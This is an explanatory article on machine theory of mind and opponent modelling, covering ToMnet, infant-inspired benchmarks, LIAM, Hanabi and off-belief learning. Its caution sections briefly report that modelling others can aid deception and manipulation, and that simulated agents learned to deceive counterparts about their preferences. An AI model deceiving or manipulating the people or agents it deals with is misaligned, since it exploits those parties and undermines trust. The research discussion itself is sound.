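# Machine theory of mind and opponent modelling since 2020, measured against the understanding goals of Cooperative AI

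## What the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda asked for under "understanding"

Machine theory of mind is the ability of an AI system to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to other agents, human or artificial, and to use these to predict what they will do. Opponent modelling, which is closely related, means building a model of another agent from its behaviour, even if that agent is a teammate. Researchers had worked on both for years in games, negotiation and robotics before Cooperative AI gave them a further purpose in 2020. Cooperative AI is AI research meant to help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and its founders listed understanding other agents as one of the four capabilities that cooperation needs. Whether research has since achieved this depends a good deal on what the founders meant by "understanding".

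*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) laid out the programme. Eight researchers from DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Waterloo wrote it for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop's announcement, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), invited papers on ten topics, including "theory of mind and peer modelling".

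Dafoe and colleagues wrote the agenda partly because they thought their own field focused too much on pure conflict. Its celebrated results in chess, go, poker and StarCraft came from two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. They found that machine-learning papers directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. In their view, most situations outside the laboratory mix common and conflicting interests, and AI systems were about to enter many of them as drivers, assistants and negotiators. They sorted what cooperation needs into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can rely on, and institutions, meaning the norms and rules that support cooperation.

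The authors admired deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Language models, programs trained to predict text and now the basis of most chatbots and AI agents, appear in the paper mainly as chatbots and writing assistants. Much of the later evidence comes from systems that the agenda hardly covers.

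### A definition that covers implicit predictions

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines an agent as understanding when it "adequately takes into account" predictions of the consequences of actions, predictions of another's behaviour, or factors that contribute to that behaviour, such as the other's beliefs and preferences. Any one of these is enough, but the paper gives no measure of "adequately".

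Dafoe and colleagues also state that the predictions may be implicit. A policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) can fit the behaviour of others because evolution or trial-and-error learning eliminated the policies that did not, and it counts as understanding even if no component represents another agent. The definition is therefore wider than theory of mind, a term they keep for understanding of mental states. It also means that a researcher who finds no explicit model of other agents inside a system has not shown that the system lacks understanding in the agenda's sense.

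The paper divides understanding into four sub-problems. The first is understanding the world, which every agent needs in order to predict the effects of its actions. Other agents matter here because of partial observability, which means that an agent sees only part of the state of the world, and others may have seen the rest. For example, an investor and an entrepreneur may each be too unsure to start a business alone, even though their combined private information would show that it would be profitable. If their interests diverge too far for them to trust each other's word, they have to rely on costly signals, which are actions too hard to fake. The standard example is a good grade in a difficult course.

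Understanding behaviour means anticipating how another agent will respond to one's own actions. Game theorists build this into the idea of equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only its own. Each strategy in an equilibrium implicitly contains a correct prediction of the others. The agenda's example is tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. It rewards cooperation and punishes defection, and it is simple enough for the other side to work out. Dafoe and colleagues consider it harder to reach a cooperative equilibrium than to sustain one, because agents have not yet experienced the new arrangement working. They also doubt that studying behaviour alone will usually be enough, because the space of strategies is too large to search, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and agents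 may have reasons to disguise theirs. The agenda therefore turns to the causes of behaviour.

Preferences are among those causes. People often cannot state their preferences completely, may not have full access to them, and may misstate them on purpose where interests conflict. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer goals from the actions of an agent that ignores the observer. In "assistance games", by contrast, the observed party wants the observer to learn and may become a better teacher. The agenda uses a small game, worked through below, to illustrate why preferences matter.

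Recursive beliefs are beliefs about others' beliefs, which may themselves be about one's own. A driver who sees a pedestrian staring at a phone should consider whether the pedestrian knows about the car. If the two make eye contact, each knows that the other knows, and both can act on that. Money depends on a longer chain of such beliefs. People accept it because they expect others to accept it, and those others expect the same. Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that humans manage at least seven levels of this reasoning, though later experiments with revised tasks found that people struggled at the fifth.

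### What ignorance of the other side costs

The paper's first example is a one-sided assurance game. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work together. Column prefers C whatever Row does. In each cell, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
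| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Suppose Row believes that Column will choose C with probability *p*. Row's expected payoff is then *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = 1.1*p* − 0.1 from choosing C, and 1 − *p* from choosing D. C has the higher expected payoff only if 2.1*p* > 1.1, so *p* must be above 11/21, or about 0.52.

A Row who knows nothing about Column and treats the two choices as equally likely falls just short of this. Row expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so Row picks D. Column picks C, which is better for Column in either case. They end up with 0 and 0.5 when they could have had 1 each. Row loses a full point and Column half a point because of a 0.05 difference in Row's expected payoffs, even though neither wished the other any harm. Seeing Column's payoffs would have let Row predict Column's choice and pick C too.

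The example flatters understanding somewhat. It works because the game has a single equilibrium, which is also the best outcome for both. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare apart, both players may know all the payoffs and still fail to meet, since hunting hare is an equilibrium too; there they need communication. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma even that does not help:

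| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player a higher score whether the other player cooperates (1.5 instead of 1) or defects (0 instead of −0.5), so two players who understand each other perfectly both defect and get 0. They lack a way to commit themselves, such as a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. An AI system may therefore fail to cooperate for reasons unrelated to how well it understands other agents.

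### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish Cooperative AI from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment concerns "vertical" coordination between a human principal and the machine that acts on the human's behalf. The human's wishes have priority, and if alignment succeeds, the two have purely common interests. Cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" coordination among two or more principals whose preferences all count. Researchers take those preferences as given and study how the parties can benefit each other, which involves bargaining, trust and credible promises.

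Learning what somebody wants helps with both vertical and horizontal problems, so it is easy to credit a result to the wrong one. An assistant that infers its user's goal has solved a vertical problem. It has not had to deal with a party that might hide its preferences or gain at the user's expense. Horizontal problems have since become practical ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents that work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

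### Two cautions

The agenda points out that recursive reasoning can destroy cooperation, so it does not ask for as much mind-reading as possible. Its example is again the Prisoner's Dilemma, now repeated a fixed number of times. Over three rounds with the payoffs above, steady cooperation would give each player a total of 3. But in the third round neither has a future to protect, so both defect. A player who knows that the other knows this has no reason to cooperate in the second round either, and one more layer of the same knowledge removes cooperation from the first. Both players end with 0. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. If the players' mutual knowledge of the game's length is only two layers deep, they cannot carry the argument back to the first round, and cooperation there can survive.

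This is a point about idealised players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The entry also reports a 1982 result by Kreps and colleagues that if rational players merely think it possible that the other is playing tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. There are also many equilibria with little cooperation, so this doubt makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The entry remarks that it may seem unfortunate that players can cooperate only because of something they don't know.

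Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments with people. In public goods games, where participants decide how much money to put into a common project, studies from 2012 and 2014 had found larger contributions under time pressure, as if reflection made people selfish. That evidence was already weak when they cited it, so the caution about recursion should rest on the theory alone. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications of the 2012 experiment. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones gave 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original. But excluding everyone who missed the limit can itself produce such a gap. Taken together with the analysis that included those people, the results are consistent with selection bias and no causal effect of time pressure.

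The agenda also cautions that understanding can serve threats as well as cooperation, since whoever understands a partner's needs also understands a target's weaknesses. It offers the hopeful hypothesis that mutual gains in coercive skill will largely cancel out, as they do when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This presupposes that both sides improve. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million commitment, has several of the agenda's authors among its trustees and advisors. It also warns that understanding other agents can improve deception and manipulation as well as cooperation, so it looks for research that advances cooperative capabilities faster than those that can also be used for harm.

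Both cautions appear in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a set of simulations from 2023. Agents that reason one level deep about the other side learn to deceive it about their preferences. A seller that reasons one level deeper anticipates this, becomes sceptical of all buyers and prices conservatively. An agent at the third level has few options left and behaves much like one at the first, so the extra depth gives it hardly any advantage. The computation also grows quickly. With *M* possible models of the other agent, reasoning at level *k* means solving *M* to the power *k* planning problems, so ten candidate models require solving a thousand problems at level three.

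### Five tests for what followed

The agenda set no metrics and does not state how accurately an agent must predict its partners, on which task, or by when, so later results cannot simply be judged a pass or a fail against it. That gap remains. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, marks work on "definitions, metrics and methods" for evaluating such capabilities as high priority. As late as August 2026, according to the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued that safe multi-agent AI will require systems to model whom they interact with, how those agents think and how their behaviour changes.

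Some standard is still needed, so the five tests in the table were devised for this reference. Dafoe and his co-authors did not propose them, but each has some basis in what they wrote.

| Test | What a line of research has to show | Foothold in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The system predicts another agent better than a baseline that does not model that agent | "predictions of another's behaviour", in the definition |
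| New partners | The result holds with agents that were absent from training | The contrast between general cooperative intelligence and a kind that is "brittle to changes" |
| Use | What the system infers about the other agent changes what it does | "takes into account", in the definition |
| Joint gain | Both sides do better, also where their interests partly conflict | Joint welfare as the aim of the field, and the call for research on mixed motives |
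| Soundness | The measure withstood criticism from other researchers | The demand for tasks in which cooperative capabilities are "measurable" |

The prediction test includes a baseline because accuracy alone can mislead. If nine out of ten Columns choose C, a program that always forecasts C is right 90% of the time without having learned anything about the particular Column it faces. The test also can't assess every system, because the agenda accepts implicit predictions. A system may count as understanding without producing a forecast that can be scored, and then the evidence has to come from how it acts.

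New partners matter because researchers commonly train such systems through self-play, in which an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself and gets no practice with other kinds of partner. The agent can then seem to understand others very well when it has only learned the habits of its copies. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that coped well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who inch forward at intersections.

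Use and joint gain have to be assessed together. In the assurance game, a Row who always chooses C without considering Column gets the best outcome if Column also chooses C. Against a Column who insists on D, the same Row gets −0.1, where a Row who had noticed would have got 1. A good joint result is therefore evidence of understanding only if the system's behaviour changes with the partner. A poor joint result does not necessarily show a lack of understanding, because players in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can understand each other and still miss the joint gain when they cannot commit to cooperating. A system that uses its inferences to exploit the other side passes on use but fails on joint gain, so the scoring also reflects the agenda's concern about coercion.

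Soundness has the least basis in the agenda's text. The agenda called for measurable capabilities but did not discuss what follows when a measure turns out to track something else. That omission mattered later, especially in the dispute over false-belief tests of language models, which check whether a model can tell what a person believes when the belief is wrong. A high or low score is weak evidence about a capability if other researchers have found serious flaws in the test.

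All five tests concern whether somebody delivered the capability, not whether the agenda caused it. Several of these lines of research began before 2020. Sarit Kraus argued for studying mixed-motive cooperation in 1997. A survey of machine learning in multi-agent cooperation stressed "teammate modelling" in 2005, and by 2018 there was enough work on agents that model other agents to fill a separate survey. ToMnet, a network that learns to predict other agents, also dates from 2018, and Dafoe and colleagues themselves cite the cooperative games Hanabi and Overcooked as signs that the field was already moving in the direction they proposed. Much of the work after 2020 continues these lines and would probably have happened without the agenda. It can still count towards the goal, but crediting the agenda would require other evidence, such as a grant, a workshop or researchers who state that they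 took up the problem because of it.

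## ToMnet and later networks that learn to predict other agents

Much of the later work on machine theory of mind starts from ToMnet, a network that DeepMind researchers built two years before the agenda appeared. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) designed it to watch an unfamiliar agent briefly and then predict what that agent would do next. Earlier systems usually inferred an agent's goals from its behaviour, using a hand-written model in which agents plan rationally apart from some random error. ToMnet instead learns from examples how agents behave and which clues distinguish one agent from another.

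### How ToMnet works

Rabinowitz and colleagues treated this as a problem of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In each round of training, ToMnet receives recordings of a single unnamed agent and has to predict what that agent will do in a new situation. The next round usually brings a different agent, so memorising individuals does not help much. The network improves by learning what the whole population has in common and which details of an agent's past help to predict its future. The researchers call the shared knowledge stored in the network's weights a "general theory of mind", and the summary it computes for one individual an "agent-specific theory of mind". In statistical terms, these are a prior and a posterior, the expectations before and after seeing evidence about the individual.

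ToMnet has three parts, which are trained together. The character network turns each of the agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds these embeddings up. The sum, called the character embedding, can capture whatever stays constant about the agent, such as its favourite object. The mental-state network takes the character embedding and the current episode so far, and produces another embedding for things that change during the episode, such as what the agent has already seen.

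The prediction network takes both embeddings and the current grid layout as input. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability of the agent eventually consuming each object, and a map of the squares where the agent is likely to spend its time. Training doesn't specify what the embeddings should represent, so they come to contain whatever makes the predictions more accurate.

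### Results in the grid worlds

The agents moved on 11-by-11 grids with randomly placed walls and a few coloured objects. At each step, an agent could move in one of four directions or stay still.

The simplest agents ignored their surroundings and picked each of five actions with a fixed probability. A parameter α determined how evenly the agents in a population spread their choices. An ideal observer who has seen an action *n* times in *N* observations should expect it next with probability (α + *n*)/(5α + *N*). When α = 0.01, most agents strongly favour one action, so seeing one move to the left raises the probability of "left" from 0.20 to 1.01/1.05, or 0.96. When α = 3, it rises only to 4/16, or 0.25. ToMnet was not given this formula, but its estimates came close to the ideal after training on 1,000 agents per population.

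Other agents planned routes to a preferred object. For some of them, the researchers made the penalty for each step fifty times as large, so these agents mostly took the nearest object. ToMnet often needed only one past episode to distinguish the two kinds. If an agent had walked a long way to reach the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would do so again.

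The most informative figures come from agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see a 5-by-5 window but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. They scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability that ToMnet assigned to the agent's actual next action, so lower is better. Without the character and mental-state networks, the score on the new agents was 1.12. Adding only the mental-state network lowered it to 0.98, adding only the character network lowered it to 0.86, and adding both lowered it to 0.73. With both, the typical probability assigned to the correct action rose from about 0.33 to 0.48. When the researchers shuffled the character embeddings among the agents, the score worsened to 1.69, which shows that the network was using information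 about individual agents.

ToMnet also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored mazes by following the right-hand wall and one that followed the left-hand wall.

### The experiment on false beliefs

The best-known experiment adapts the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which somebody moves Sally's toy while she is away and the child has to say where she will look for it. In the grid version, an agent with a 5-by-5 field of view passes its favourite object but must visit another square before returning to consume it. When the agent reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. If the favourite object's old location is at most two squares away, the agent sees the swap and becomes much less likely to turn back. If the old location is further away, the agent does not see the swap and still heads there.

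ToMnet's input covered the whole grid, including swaps that the agent missed, but it still predicted that the agent would go back to the old location after an unseen swap. Its predictions were less sharp than the agents' real behaviour because it overestimated how much distant changes would affect them. The pattern also appeared when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the network on recordings without any swaps, which surprised them. In such recordings an object always lies where the agent last saw it, so the network could have predicted the agent's behaviour from the object's actual position.

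It is debatable how much this shows about beliefs, because a rule about behaviour, such as "agents return to where they last passed their favourite object", would produce similar forecasts. Whether ToMnet models beliefs or only behaviour matters little under the 2020 agenda, which accepts implicit predictions, but it matters for the claim that ToMnet has a theory of mind. The researchers thought this kind of ability can arise simply from observing competent agents that see only part of their world, and they did not credit any special feature of the architecture.

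The researchers also trained ToMnet to state other agents' beliefs explicitly. The agents reported where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. The method worked, but the researchers doubted it would scale, because observers outside the laboratory rarely get such a complete record of what others believe.

Another weakness of ToMnet is how much training it needs. In most experiments it trained on 32 million examples, in two million batches of 16. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relays a comparison by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who said that the trained network infers goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

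### Tests borrowed from infant psychology

ToMnet's test agents were new, but they came from the same populations as the training agents and mostly moved through the same kinds of maze. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether such networks can apply what they have learned to different kinds of situations. It borrows a method from psychologists who study babies, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. A network is shown eight short videos of an agent and then two possible continuations, one expected and one unexpected. The researchers treat prediction error as surprise and count a pair as correct if the error is larger for the unexpected continuation, so guessing gives 50%.

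In one task, an agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects trade places. An observer who has understood that the agent likes that object should expect the agent to take a new path to it, while an observer who has only noted the direction of travel should expect the agent to go to the other object.

Gandhi and colleagues provided 28,000 training episodes, all showing ordinary behaviour, and tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next action, one using a recurrent network to process the videos in order and the other using a simpler network. The third predicted the next video frame. The table gives their accuracy in per cent beside that of a Bayesian model from the following year.

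| What the observer should expect | Simple action network | Recurrent action network | Video network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers an object, wherever it lies | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| A preference belongs to one agent, not to all | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| The agent settles for another object only if its favourite is out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
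| The agent takes an efficient path, unless it has been inefficient before | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
| The agent fetches a key only if a barrier is in the way | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |

The networks had learned the training tasks well, including one in which agents showed consistent preferences between two objects next to them, but they failed when they had to combine these preferences with navigation. The recurrent and video networks mostly predicted that an agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which one it had chosen eight times before. The simple network did much worse than chance because it had linked the preference to a place. Even the better scores are partly misleading. On pairs where the agent had wandered aimlessly in all eight videos, the video network was right 50.1% of the time because it kept predicting efficient paths. In the key task, the networks relied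 on the rule that agents go straight to the object, and they scored only 47.1% to 62.9% when a barrier made the key necessary.

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, reached a similar result with 3D animations. Their 3,360 trials also cover hidden obstacles and the trade-off between effort and reward. Their model, ToMnet-G, extends ToMnet with a component that represents every object and obstacle separately. When trained on every type of trial, it was right 90% of the time, about the same as a single human rater at 91%. This is weak evidence of understanding, because accuracy fell to 65% on types of trial left out of its training, and to 71% when a whole scenario was left out. In one omitted type, the surprising video showed the agent passing straight through a wall, and ToMnet-G ranked only 5% of the pairs correctly. It had also learned shortcuts in the familiar trials. In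 two types, the agent always moved away from the object behind the difficult obstacle, and the network could use this cue without working out what the agent wanted.

### What the Bayesian models had built in

Bayesian models handled both benchmarks far better. Shu and colleagues' model scored 96% with full training and 94% in both tests with omissions. The right-hand column of the table above shows the results from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022). The model in that paper assumes from the start that agents prefer some objects to others, plan their paths, differ in efficiency and rule out objects they cannot reach. It then only has to estimate one agent's preferences and efficiency from eight examples, and it rates later behaviour as surprising when it does not fit.

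These assumptions match the benchmark's five tasks almost one for one. The model also received the positions of agents and objects directly, while the neural networks had to work from images. In the AGENT comparison, both systems got exact positions, but the Bayesian model also had a planner and a physics engine. The results show that knowledge about goals and costs is enough to solve these tasks when someone supplies it, but they don't show how a machine could acquire it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that building it in gets harder as environments and goals become more realistic.

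Later networks narrowed the gap. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) combined a network that represents relations between objects with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. They report the best performance so far on three of the five tasks, with improvements of up to 48.9%, presumably over other learned networks, since the Bayesian model had left almost no room for improvement. Their network could tie preferences to particular agents. The failures of 2021 were thus partly due to the particular networks tested, and they do not show that learning from observation cannot work.

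### Infants on the infant benchmark

When Gandhi and colleagues published the benchmark, nobody had tested it on babies. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested infants over Zoom in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*. In the larger of two experiments, 58 infants aged 11 months took part in 288 sessions covering six tasks. They looked reliably longer at the unexpected outcome in only two tasks, one where an agent went to a different object than before (p = .049) and one where an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = .008). There was no reliable difference in the other four, though in the task with two agents the infants tended to look longer at the outcome that the benchmark counts as expected.

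The researchers then compared the babies' looking times with the prediction errors of three ToMnet-style networks. The mismatch ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, where 0 would be perfect agreement. A baseline that assigns no surprise to anything did better, at 0.143, but it had an advantage because the babies showed so little surprise in four of the six tasks. The networks' failure on the object-preference task, which the babies passed in both experiments, is clearer evidence against them. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, later found that a video transformer matched the infants more closely, though its errors still revealed problems.

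The study also casts doubt on the benchmark's expected answers, which come from earlier experiments with other displays. The infants' responses did not match most of these answers. Stojnić and colleagues offer plausible explanations but did not test them. For example, the infants had no way of knowing what a key was for, and a new agent may have drawn their attention simply by being new. Until someone tests these explanations, a score of 99% means that a model agrees with the psychologists' theory of what infants know, and it should not be called "infant-level". AGENT's expected answers are better supported, because 300 adults rated a quarter of its test trials and their average ratings agreed with the expected answers in every case.

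### From watching to acting

ToMnet predicts what another agent will do but does not act on its predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues said an important next step was to put it inside an agent that has to act among others. They also left open how to make predictions when the observer cannot see everything. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced LIAM, a method that addresses both points.

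In LIAM, an encoder compresses the agent's history of its own observations and actions into an embedding. During training, a decoder uses the embedding to reconstruct what the other agent is observing and doing. Reconstruction errors train both networks, so the embedding comes to contain the information about the other agent that can be inferred from the agent's own history. The agent's policy takes the embedding and the current observation as input and learns to choose actions through reinforcement learning. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder or the other agent's true observations and actions, and uses only its own history.

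Papoudakis and colleagues found that LIAM could earn significantly higher returns than baselines without agent modelling. They also state that it cannot work unless the other agent's actions affect what LIAM's agent observes. Otherwise the history contains no clues about the other agent, and the embedding describes an average of all the agents that LIAM's agent might be facing. They left open how to extend the method to settings where several agents learn at the same time, which is common in multi-agent training and means that their behaviour keeps changing.

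### When the extra model helps

A higher return does not show why the model helped. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027; released in October 2026 ahead of a May conference) examines this in a game where two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 map. Walls and limited vision hide much of the map, which the researchers call fog. A transformer reads the learner's recent observations and produces a heatmap of where the opponent is probably heading. The network that chooses the learner's moves receives this heatmap as an extra map layer, and the baseline is the same network without the heatmap. After each episode, the place where the opponent found food becomes the transformer's training target for the steps that led there.

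The transformer had to be trained in advance. Otherwise, the early heatmaps were mostly noise, so the network learned to ignore them and rarely started using them again.

On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, where an evenly matched player would get 3.5, the model raised the learner's score by 0.64 pieces per game under thick fog and 0.41 under thin fog. These gains were against the opponent used in training, with the more stable of two training set-ups. Against another food-seeking opponent that the learner had not met, the gains were 0.31 and 0.52. They almost disappeared, at 0.12 and 0.02, against a "tracker" that always knew where the learner was and tried to beat it to the nearest food. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that predicting a forager's destination gives the learner new information, whereas the tracker simply targets the learner itself. On a denser map, the model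 also added little wherever the baseline had trained successfully, because losing one piece of food matters little when another is close by.

They blanked the heatmap after training to test whether the learner used it. In the stable set-up, with thick fog and the familiar opponent, the learner's result dropped from 3.33 to 2.23 pieces, about half a piece below the baseline, so the policy had come to depend on the inference. In the less stable set-up, part of the advantage survived the blanking, and against the tracker under thick fog all of it did. There the model had mainly helped the learner to learn a decent policy. A better return can therefore come from smoother training, and doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is using its predictions about the opponent.

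Some of the benefit could come from information that is easier to obtain. When both learners also had a map of estimated positions, the average lead against the familiar opponent shrank from 0.96 to 0.04 pieces under thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 under thick fog. Each setting had only three training runs, and the gain of 0.31 against the unfamiliar forager had an equally large standard deviation. The heatmap summarises a history that the baseline never receives, so some of the gain may come from memory alone.

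### What became of the ToMnet line

Researchers have kept building on ToMnet. Mao and colleagues describe CogToM, a 2020 model that predicts other agents from stored experiences, and ToMnet+, which predicts social preferences. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) lists TOMMY, a memory-augmented network, and MToMnet, which uses people's gaze and body language and has a separate network for each person. He considers nearly all past efforts partial because their builders chose a technique before defining the problem. He also argues that a theory of mind should keep learning from experience. ToMnet updates its model of each individual, but what it has learned about agents in general stays fixed after training.

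Interest seems to have moved to language models. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) compares ToMnet with newer systems built on language models, such as MindForge, ToM-Agent and AutoToM (all 2025). AutoToM uses language models to automate the kind of Bayesian inference that did well on the infant tasks. Neither review counts publications, so they don't show that the older line of work has ended, and the foraging study shows that people still train dedicated networks to model opponents.

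### Scores on the five tests

| Test | Networks that watch (ToMnet and successors) | Networks whose predictions feed a policy (LIAM, the foraging model) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Pass: the full ToMnet clearly beat a version without its character and mental-state networks | Indirect evidence, mostly from returns |
| New partners | Partial: new agents of a familiar kind, but poor transfer to new situations | Partial: gains against one new forager, none to speak of against a tracker |
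| Use | Fail: no action depends on the forecast | Pass under some conditions, as the blanked heatmap shows |
| Joint gain | Not tested | Not shown: one agent's food was the other's loss, and LIAM's reported gains are those of the agent it controls |
| Soundness | Partial: adults confirmed AGENT's answers, infants only part of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's | Partial: a useful ablation, but few runs and a baseline without the same history |

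The mark for new partners in the right-hand column is generous. The learner had never played against the unfamiliar forager, but the transformer that produced the learner's heatmaps had seen that type of agent in pretraining. The result shows that the policy carried over to a new opponent, but leaves open whether the opponent model would work on a type of agent it had never seen.

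## Hanabi and Overcooked: playing with partners never met in training

The foraging agents in the previous section were rivals. When two agents share a goal, both do worse if one has a wrong model of the other, and the hardest case is a partner the agent has never met. Researchers have studied this mostly in two games. Hanabi is a card game that the 2020 agenda named as a setting where recursive beliefs should matter, and Overcooked is a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen.

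### What a hint means in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players jointly build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in another player's hand. Discarding recovers a token. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25. After three misplayed cards the game ends with a score of zero.

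Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) because hints are too scarce for players to rely on their literal content alone. They calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to reveal both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it wants to play. Players therefore have to ask why a teammate gave a hint, and even beginners do this in their first game. A hint carries this extra meaning only if the giver expects the receiver to look for it and the receiver knows that.

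In an example adapted from Bard and colleagues, the same hint means different things depending on how deeply the players reason. Ann, Ben and Cara move in that order. The red stack is empty, and the white 2 is the only 2 that can be played. Ann tells Cara that one of Cara's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which nobody can play yet.

Taken literally, the hint gives Cara only the card's number and no reason to play it. If she asks why Ann used a token on it, she will conclude that it is the white 2 and play it by mistake. Ben moves before her and can reason one step further. He sees that the card is red, predicts Cara's mistake, and assumes that Ann predicted it too. Ann's hint then makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1, so he plays his newest card, though nobody has told him anything about it. If he is right, Cara's red 2 becomes playable, and the team can place two cards for one token. If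 Ben reasons less deeply than Ann expected, Cara misplays and the team loses one of its three lives.

### Private conventions

Agents trained through self-play can get close to the maximum score in Hanabi. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues report in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) that SPARTA, a 2019 method, averages 24.61 points with two players. Such agents score highly partly by inventing codes, such as hinting "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left" (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). Any such code works if both players have learned it, and self-play doesn't favour one over another, so separate training runs of the same program settle on different codes. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mark a teammate's fourth card for discarding, and another that used them to indicate which card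 to play.

The usual test for this is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Bard and colleagues' agents scored 20 or more with their own copies, but some of them scored almost nothing with any other partner. The researchers also paired learned agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program. SmartBot crashed every time because its code relied on partners never making certain moves, and the learned agents made them.

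### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to train agents that cannot form such codes. They illustrated the problem with a smaller game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points if he guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point.

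Self-play agents use the lamp and score 10 when paired with copies of themselves. But some learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so in cross-play they score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Removing the barrier instead scores 5 with any sensible Bob.

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed, simple policy π₀, normally one that picks moves at random, and computes a new policy π₁ from it. For each possible move *a*, the agent estimates

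Q(*a* | *h*) = Σ B₀(*x* | *h*) × [R(*x*, *a*) + V₁(*x*, *a*)]

Here *h* is everything the player has seen and done so far, and *x* is one possible full history of the game, hidden cards included. The sum runs over all such histories. B₀(*x* | *h*) is the probability of *x* on the assumption that π₀ produced every past move. R is the immediate reward, and V₁ is the expected later reward if everybody follows π₁ from then on. The agent turns these estimates into a policy:

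π₁(*a* | *h*) = exp(Q(*a* | *h*)/T) / Σ exp(Q(*a*′ | *h*)/T)

The denominator sums over all available moves *a*′. When T is small, the agent nearly always chooses the move with the highest Q.

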